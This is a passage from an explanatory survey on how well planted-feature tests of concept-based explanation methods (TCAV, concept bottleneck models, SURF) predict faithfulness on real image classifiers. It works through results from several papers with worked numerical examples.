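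The researchers measured some of this noise by giving the same review and instruction to two workers in 176 cases. The ratings of the two edited versions mostly differed by one star at most, but a one-star difference is larger than the average effect of several of the edits. Averages over thousands of pairs can still be reliable, but the answer for a single review is much less so.

Generated pictures have a similar weakness. The labels in SUB are correct only if the generator drew what the researchers asked for and left the rest of the bird unchanged. Colour was the easiest property to change and texture the hardest. For texture, the researchers had to name a second species with the right texture in the prompt. The generator could then add other features of that species, and a model that reacts to those would seem to have misread the texture.

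Using existing photographs doesn't avoid the problem. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 of them used CUB. They say its faults include label errors, missing values and subjective concepts. When a model fails on such data, it's hard to tell whether the model or the labels are wrong. They present their own datasets as tools for diagnosing faults, not for ranking models, and expect findings to carry over to real tasks with the same structure. For example, their Sudoku results should apply to checking forms, because a form is also valid only if every condition holds. It is reasonable to expect errors to add up in the same way, but the percentages may not carry over.

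More realistic pictures may not always make a test more informative. Hesse and colleagues tried photographic backgrounds and textured parts for their birds, but the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions, so they kept the simpler version. Their dataset was harder than one with a single planted cue because of the number of parts and the ways to combine them, which reduced certainty about the correct answer only slightly.

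Even with natural inputs, researchers can measure exactly how a classifier's output differs between two versions of an input. But they can't be sure that the two versions differ only in the concept the edit was meant to change. This uncertainty matters most when methods have similar errors. The difference between 0.59 and 0.61 in direction error on the reviews is too small to mean much, given how much two workers' edits can differ. The gap between ConceptSHAP's overall error of 1.25 and the 0.94 for random guesses is too large for the workers' edits to explain.

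## What does a pass say about faithfulness on a real classifier?

People test explanation methods on planted features because they want to use them on classifiers whose deciding features nobody knows. They infer that a method that was right in the test will also be right on those classifiers. But the same method can explain one network correctly and another incorrectly. The earlier calculation of what a pass is worth made the inference look safer than it is, because it assumed faithfulness was a fixed property of a method.

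Inferring from a pass that the method is faithful on a real classifier is reasonable only if the real case resembles the test in the ways that affect the method. The network has to encode the concept in a form the method can detect, usually a single direction in one layer, and the user has to choose a layer where the concept is encoded that way. The feature has to be about as strong as the planted one and no more correlated with other features. The example images also have to isolate the concept as well as the test images did.

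### Different example images, different explanations

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept the network fixed and changed only the example images. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The images came from ADE20k and Pascal, two collections in which people have labelled the objects. One method the researchers tested fits a weighted sum of the labelled concepts to the network's predictions and reports the concepts with the largest weights.

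| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Anyone who saw only the ADE20k column would probably find it convincing. Vocabulary may explain some of the disagreement, since a collection without labelled ice rinks can't produce "ice rink" as an answer, but it doesn't explain why a dog should matter for cornfields. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and only 0.5% of the ADE20k images, so the two collections also provide very different evidence about dogs.

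For TCAV, they fitted a separate vector for each of 32 concepts in each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92% in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. (AUC is the probability that a vector scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it.) But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, so they were almost at right angles.

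The collections may not have caused the whole difference between the vectors, because many directions can separate the same examples. Two vectors could differ a lot even if both came from the same collection. Fitting vectors to two halves of ADE20k would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Nearly perpendicular vectors can also give the same TCAV score. For example, if the gradient is $(1, 1)$, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have a sensitivity of 1.

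Ramaswamy and colleagues advise users to pick example images that resemble the network's training data. That should prevent answers like "dog" for cornfields. But if horses nearly always stand on grass in the training data, they will in the example images too, and the vector for "horse" may partly be a vector for grass.

### Vectors that detect the surroundings

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a vector can do when it detects only what tends to accompany a concept. They used a standard image network, ResNet50, and 148 kinds of object. For "horse", the procedure is:

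1. Fit an ordinary concept vector to 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses until it has mistaken 50 of them for horses.
3. Fit a second vector that separates these 50 mistakes from ordinary images without horses.

The second vector comes from a training set that contains no horses. On new images, the deliberately misaligned vectors still distinguished pictures with the concept from pictures without it 74% of the time, averaged over all the concepts. The ordinary vectors did so 81% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so the misaligned vectors kept about three quarters of the advantage over guessing. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are different objects from similar rooms.

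A user who checks only a concept vector's accuracy therefore can't tell whether it detects horses or pastures. But some of the images mistaken for horses may show cows, which share legs, fur and a body shape with horses, so the overlap may not all come from the background. A vector that learned those features would be closer to "horse" than the label "misaligned" suggests.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the role of the background directly by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. The accuracy of ordinary vectors fell from 83% to 55%, while the accuracy of vectors fitted to outlines of the objects fell only from 63% to 59%. No variant did better than 61%, which may be because the altered images were hard for this network, which had never been trained on cut-out objects. But the much larger fall for ordinary vectors is good evidence that they depended more on the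 background.

A small example shows how this can let TCAV pass a planted-feature test and then fail on photographs. Let the first of two activations stand for the body of a horse and the second for grass. Because most of the horses in the example photographs stand on grass, the fitted CAV for "horse" is $(0.8, 0.6)$. In a scene classifier, the gradient of the score for "golf course" is $(-0.5, 3)$ in every image, so adding a horse would lower the score slightly. The sensitivity is

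$$(-0.5) \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.6 = 1.4$$

The TCAV score is 1, so the user concludes that horses make the network more likely to answer "golf course". In a planted-feature dataset, horses would appear equally often on every background. The fitted CAV would then be $(1, 0)$ and the sensitivity $-0.5$, which gives the correct score of 0. The two cases use the same network and formula and differ only in the example images.

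The same paper contains evidence in TCAV's favour. ResNet50 distinguishes 1,000 classes, of which 117 are dog breeds, so a vector for "dog" should raise the scores of those classes more than others. It did so with every fitting method tested. Moving towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, and those of most other classes close to 50% of the time. This is a test on a real classifier where part of the answer is almost certain. It shows that the vectors contain something specific to dogs, but the pattern is an average over many classes. A user who tests a single class has no such pattern and may not notice that a high score comes from the lawn rather than the dog.

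The result also depended on the layer. Most layers gave similar results, but in several late ones the scores for dog breeds didn't stand out. A user couldn't have spotted these layers from the accuracy of their concept vectors, since concepts usually become easier to separate towards the end of a network. Someone who has planted a feature can try several layers and keep the one that gives the right answer, but users of a real classifier don't know the right answer, and many choose a late layer because its vectors are accurate.

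Planted features can also differ from real ones in how the network encodes them. For example, vectors for "building" often reacted to the upper corners, probably because visible sky means the photograph was taken outdoors. Forcing the vector to treat every position alike reduced this problem. That restriction suits a concept that can appear anywhere, but it would remove useful information about a tag that always sits in one corner. A method can therefore improve on one kind of feature while getting worse on another.

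### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

The features planted in simple tests, such as the colour of a bar, are usually easy for a network to detect. The concepts used to explain real classifiers may be harder to detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well models could recognise concepts and scene classes, using average precision adjusted for how common each one is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird photographs in CUB, the medians were 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

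One method explained the class "bathroom" by five concepts, all of them harder to recognise than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, "toilet" 39.9%, "shower" 18.8% and "bathtub" 11.1%. Such an explanation suggests that the network first finds a bathtub and then infers a bathroom. If the network can barely find bathtubs, it must often recognise bathrooms in some other way.

Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. Their comparison probably overstates the difference, because a whole network was trained to recognise the scene classes, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of existing activations. The comparison also measures how well a model finds every instance of a concept. A network could score low for "bathtub" because it misses small or hidden bathtubs, but still rely heavily on the large ones it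 detects. A low score should make us doubt the explanation, but only changing the concept in the image would show whether the network uses it.

Passing a test with coloured bars is therefore weak evidence about "bathtub". With an obvious cue, even a poorly fitted vector may work, as in the earlier example where the vector was 80 degrees off. The vector for a weak concept must be much more accurate, especially when the concept is correlated with another that the network recognises easily.

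### Reading a concept from the wrong part of the image

Concept bottleneck models don't need a separately fitted vector, but they can learn to predict "grey tail" from the bird's head if birds with grey tails usually have similar heads. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested this by covering parts of the image. If a model predicts "grey tail" from the tail, covering the tail should change its prediction, but covering another part should not.

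The experiments used synthetic pictures with a square or a triangle in each of several places, as well as the CUB dataset and COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. In the synthetic pictures, the shape in one place gives no information about the shapes elsewhere. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability of a concept for a standard bottleneck model.

| Images | Concept's own region covered | Another concept's region covered |
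|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |

On the synthetic shapes, the model behaved almost as it should. The value of 0.5 is probably the most we can expect, because when the shape is hidden the model may always predict "square", which is right half the time. On the birds, covering the relevant part made hardly more difference than covering an irrelevant one. In one example, Raman and colleagues blacked out a bird's tail, and the model's prediction of the tail's colour didn't change. According to the caption of their table, masking on the synthetic images was left out, but the table lists values for it, so the first row should be read with some caution.

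The low numbers for birds don't by themselves show that the model relies on the wrong part of the image. The more likely reason for them is that the parts of a bird are strongly correlated. Most birds also lack most of the 112 attributes, so a model can keep predicting "no" for "red tail" when the tail is covered, but this doesn't explain why covering the other parts had almost the same effect.

Newer designs didn't solve the problem on CUB. A version that represents each concept by a vector changed its predictions by 0.035 for relevant parts and 0.034 for irrelevant ones. More varied training data helped on another measure, which compares predictions for images that share one concept but differ in others. The more combinations of concepts the training data contained, the less those other concepts affected the prediction. This fits the idea that the problem comes largely from correlations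 between concepts, which a synthetic dataset usually removes.

Raman and colleagues also searched for the most disruptive pattern of pixels they could put outside a concept's region. On the synthetic images, this changed the predicted probability by 1.0, the maximum, in models with seven layers. The same kind of model looks nearly perfect when the other regions are covered with black but fails completely in this worst case. Ordinary pictures don't contain such patterns, so covering a region is probably the better guide to how the model normally works. The worst case matters more to a user who worries about deliberate manipulation.

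### Checks that need no planted feature

Researchers can run some checks on the real classifier, which avoids the problem of transfer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed one that compares a trained network's saliency maps with those of an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld objected that a correct saliency map may be the same for both networks.

Concept explanations would face a similar objection. Suppose a trained network ignores stripes, so the accurate TCAV score for "striped" is about 0.5. The average score across many networks with random weights should also be about 0.5, so a check that required the score to change would reject a correct explanation. Comparing the trained network with one random network is also unreliable. If the trained network scores 1 and the gradients within a class are similar, about half of random networks would also score 1 by chance. A user would have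 to compare the trained network with many random ones, and a clear difference would show only that the scores depend on the weights.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja test the measures that researchers use to score faithfulness. They randomise the explanation and leave the network unchanged. An explanation made of random concepts should score worse than a correct one, and a measure that doesn't show this is no use for comparing methods.

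They work in the last layer, where a correct explanation is available. There, the network computes the score of class $i$ by multiplying the activations $h$ by a weight vector $w_i$ and adding a constant. Leaving out the constant, the score is

$$y_i = h \cdot w_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \, (h \cdot v_i), \qquad v_i = \frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert}$$

The direction $v_i$ can serve as a concept vector and the length $\lVert w_i \rVert$ as its importance. Together they reproduce the score exactly. Kumar and Ahuja then replace the importances with random numbers, and finally randomize the directions too.

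Their own measure, SURF, calculates what the class scores would be if a reader simply multiplied each concept's strength by its importance and added the results:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k} \, P_k(h)$$

Here $P_k(h)$ is the strength of concept $k$ in the image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for class $i$. SURF compares these scores with the network's. It also turns both sets of scores into probabilities, adds up the absolute differences over all classes, and halves the total. The result ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones.

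The table shows this error for a ResNet50 trained on Caltech-101, which has about a hundred object classes. The two older measures come from the papers that introduced ICE and the completeness-based method of Yeh and colleagues.

| Measure | Correct explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
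| Completeness measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure rates random directions as unfaithful, but it does not detect random importances because it never uses the importances. It only rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the original network. An explanation could therefore give a user real concepts in a meaningless order and still get a perfect score.

A fully random explanation scores far better on the completeness measure than the correct one. The measure uses an extra network with about a million learned parameters to turn concept strengths back into activations, so a good score may reflect what that network learned more than what the explanation contains. When Kumar and Ahuja trained this network with a different objective, all three explanations had an error of 0.883.

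SURF puts the explanations in the right order, but the probability errors of 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 with random directions are close for such different explanations. Adding up the concepts still gave the network's own answer for 97.5% of the images with random importances, but for only 1.3% with random directions. The probability error may be high with random importances mainly because the calculated scores are too small. If the scores are all close to zero, every class gets a probability of about 1%. Where the network gives its answer a probability of 90%, the error is then about 0.89, even if the calculated scores put that answer slightly ahead. SURF's second error, the average difference between the raw scores, separates the two cases somewhat better, at 2.70 and 3.17.

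This matters for the benchmark that Kumar and Ahuja ran with SURF. They used several discovery methods to find five concepts per class for the same network. The table lists some of the results, with the fully random explanation for comparison. CRAFT finds directions similarly to ICE, and MCD describes each concept by several directions instead of one.

| Method | Probability error | Same answer as the network |
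|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| Completeness-based method | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| Fully random explanation | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network. Measured by probability error, CRAFT is no better than random concepts, but it leads to the network's answer nine times out of ten, which might be good enough for a user who wants to know which class the concepts favour. The figures for ICE and MCD are somewhat too favourable, because both methods include a remainder that no concept describes and that a user never sees.

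The completeness-based method is the clearest example of a method that passed the synthetic test but did poorly on a real classifier. It found all five relevant shapes among 15 there, yet scored about as badly as a random explanation on SURF. The synthetic test measured whether the method could find the right concepts, while SURF measures whether the concepts add up to the class score. Yeh and colleagues chose the concepts to preserve accuracy and defined each concept's importance as its share of that accuracy, so there is no particular reason to expect the sum to match the class score.

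An explanation can also get a perfect score on SURF and still mislead. The correct explanation in the sanity check consists of the network's own weight vectors, which have no names. If someone called one of them "horse" even though it also reacts to grass, the error would still be zero. SURF works only in the last layer, because it assumes that the concepts simply add up to the class scores.

### What "faithful" commits one to

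Some of these disagreements come from the criteria themselves rather than from faulty measurements. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight existing criteria in a common form to show where they differ. Each criterion has to specify which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the responses into one number. Requiring an explanation to match the model doesn't determine any of these choices.

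Their analysis covers explanations that select input features or give them numerical importances, but the same difficulty arises with concepts. Suppose a network examines X-rays and computes the score for one class from three cues that are each present (1) or absent (0):

$$f = 6 \max(\text{tag}, \text{border}) + 4 \, \text{bones}$$

Either the hospital's tag or the border left by its scanner adds 6 points, and having both adds no more. An image with the tag, the border and the bones scores 10. One explanation includes only the tag, and another only the bones.

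| Explanation | Score with only this cue left | Score with this cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Tag" | 6 | 10 |
| "Bones" | 4 | 6 |

A criterion called sufficiency ranks explanations by how much of the score they preserve on their own, which puts "tag" first. Comprehensiveness ranks them by how much their removal lowers the score, which puts "bones" first. Both criteria describe this network correctly, because the tag contributes more by itself and the bones are harder to replace.

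Choosing a single criterion doesn't always settle the matter. Infidelity, another of the eight, uses the listed importances to predict how the score changes when someone alters the input, then averages the squared error over the alterations. Suppose one explanation gives the tag, the border and the bones importances of $(0, 0, 4)$, and another gives $(3, 3, 4)$. If we remove one cue at a time, the first explanation predicts every change correctly. The second wrongly predicts a drop of 3 for the tag and for the border, so its infidelity is $(9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6$.

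We add a fourth alteration that removes the tag and the border together, which lowers the score by 6. The first explanation predicts no change, so its infidelity rises to $36/4 = 9$. The second predicts the drop exactly, so its infidelity falls to $18/4 = 4.5$. The ranking of the two explanations has reversed, although neither the network nor the criterion's formula has changed.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They construct one model and three explanations of the same output, and each criterion ranks a different explanation first. They conclude that nobody should expect to find a single correct criterion, and that the choice must depend on how people will use the explanation.

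Their main example is the letter in which a US lender must state the principal reasons for refusing an application. Suppose a short credit history and a high use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a letter with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter. This difference would matter to an applicant with an error in their credit record. The equal division may still be a fair account of how the score arose.

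Planted-feature tests also involve such a choice, even when their designers don't mention it. Kim and colleagues removed captions, which shows whether a network can do without them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added tags to X-rays, which shows whether a tag can override the rest of the image. For the network in the example, these procedures would produce opposite answer keys. Removing the tag changes nothing while the border is there, so the first answer key would list the tag as unused. Adding the tag to an image with neither tag nor border raises the score by 6, which could easily change the predicted class, so the second would list it as used.

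A method that identifies the tag would fail the first test and pass the second, even though the network and the explanation are the same in both. A planted-feature test measures whether a method recovers one particular feature, according to the criterion used to produce the answer key. A pass is evidence about a real classifier to the extent that the user needs the same criterion there and the feature, layer and example images are similar to those in the test.
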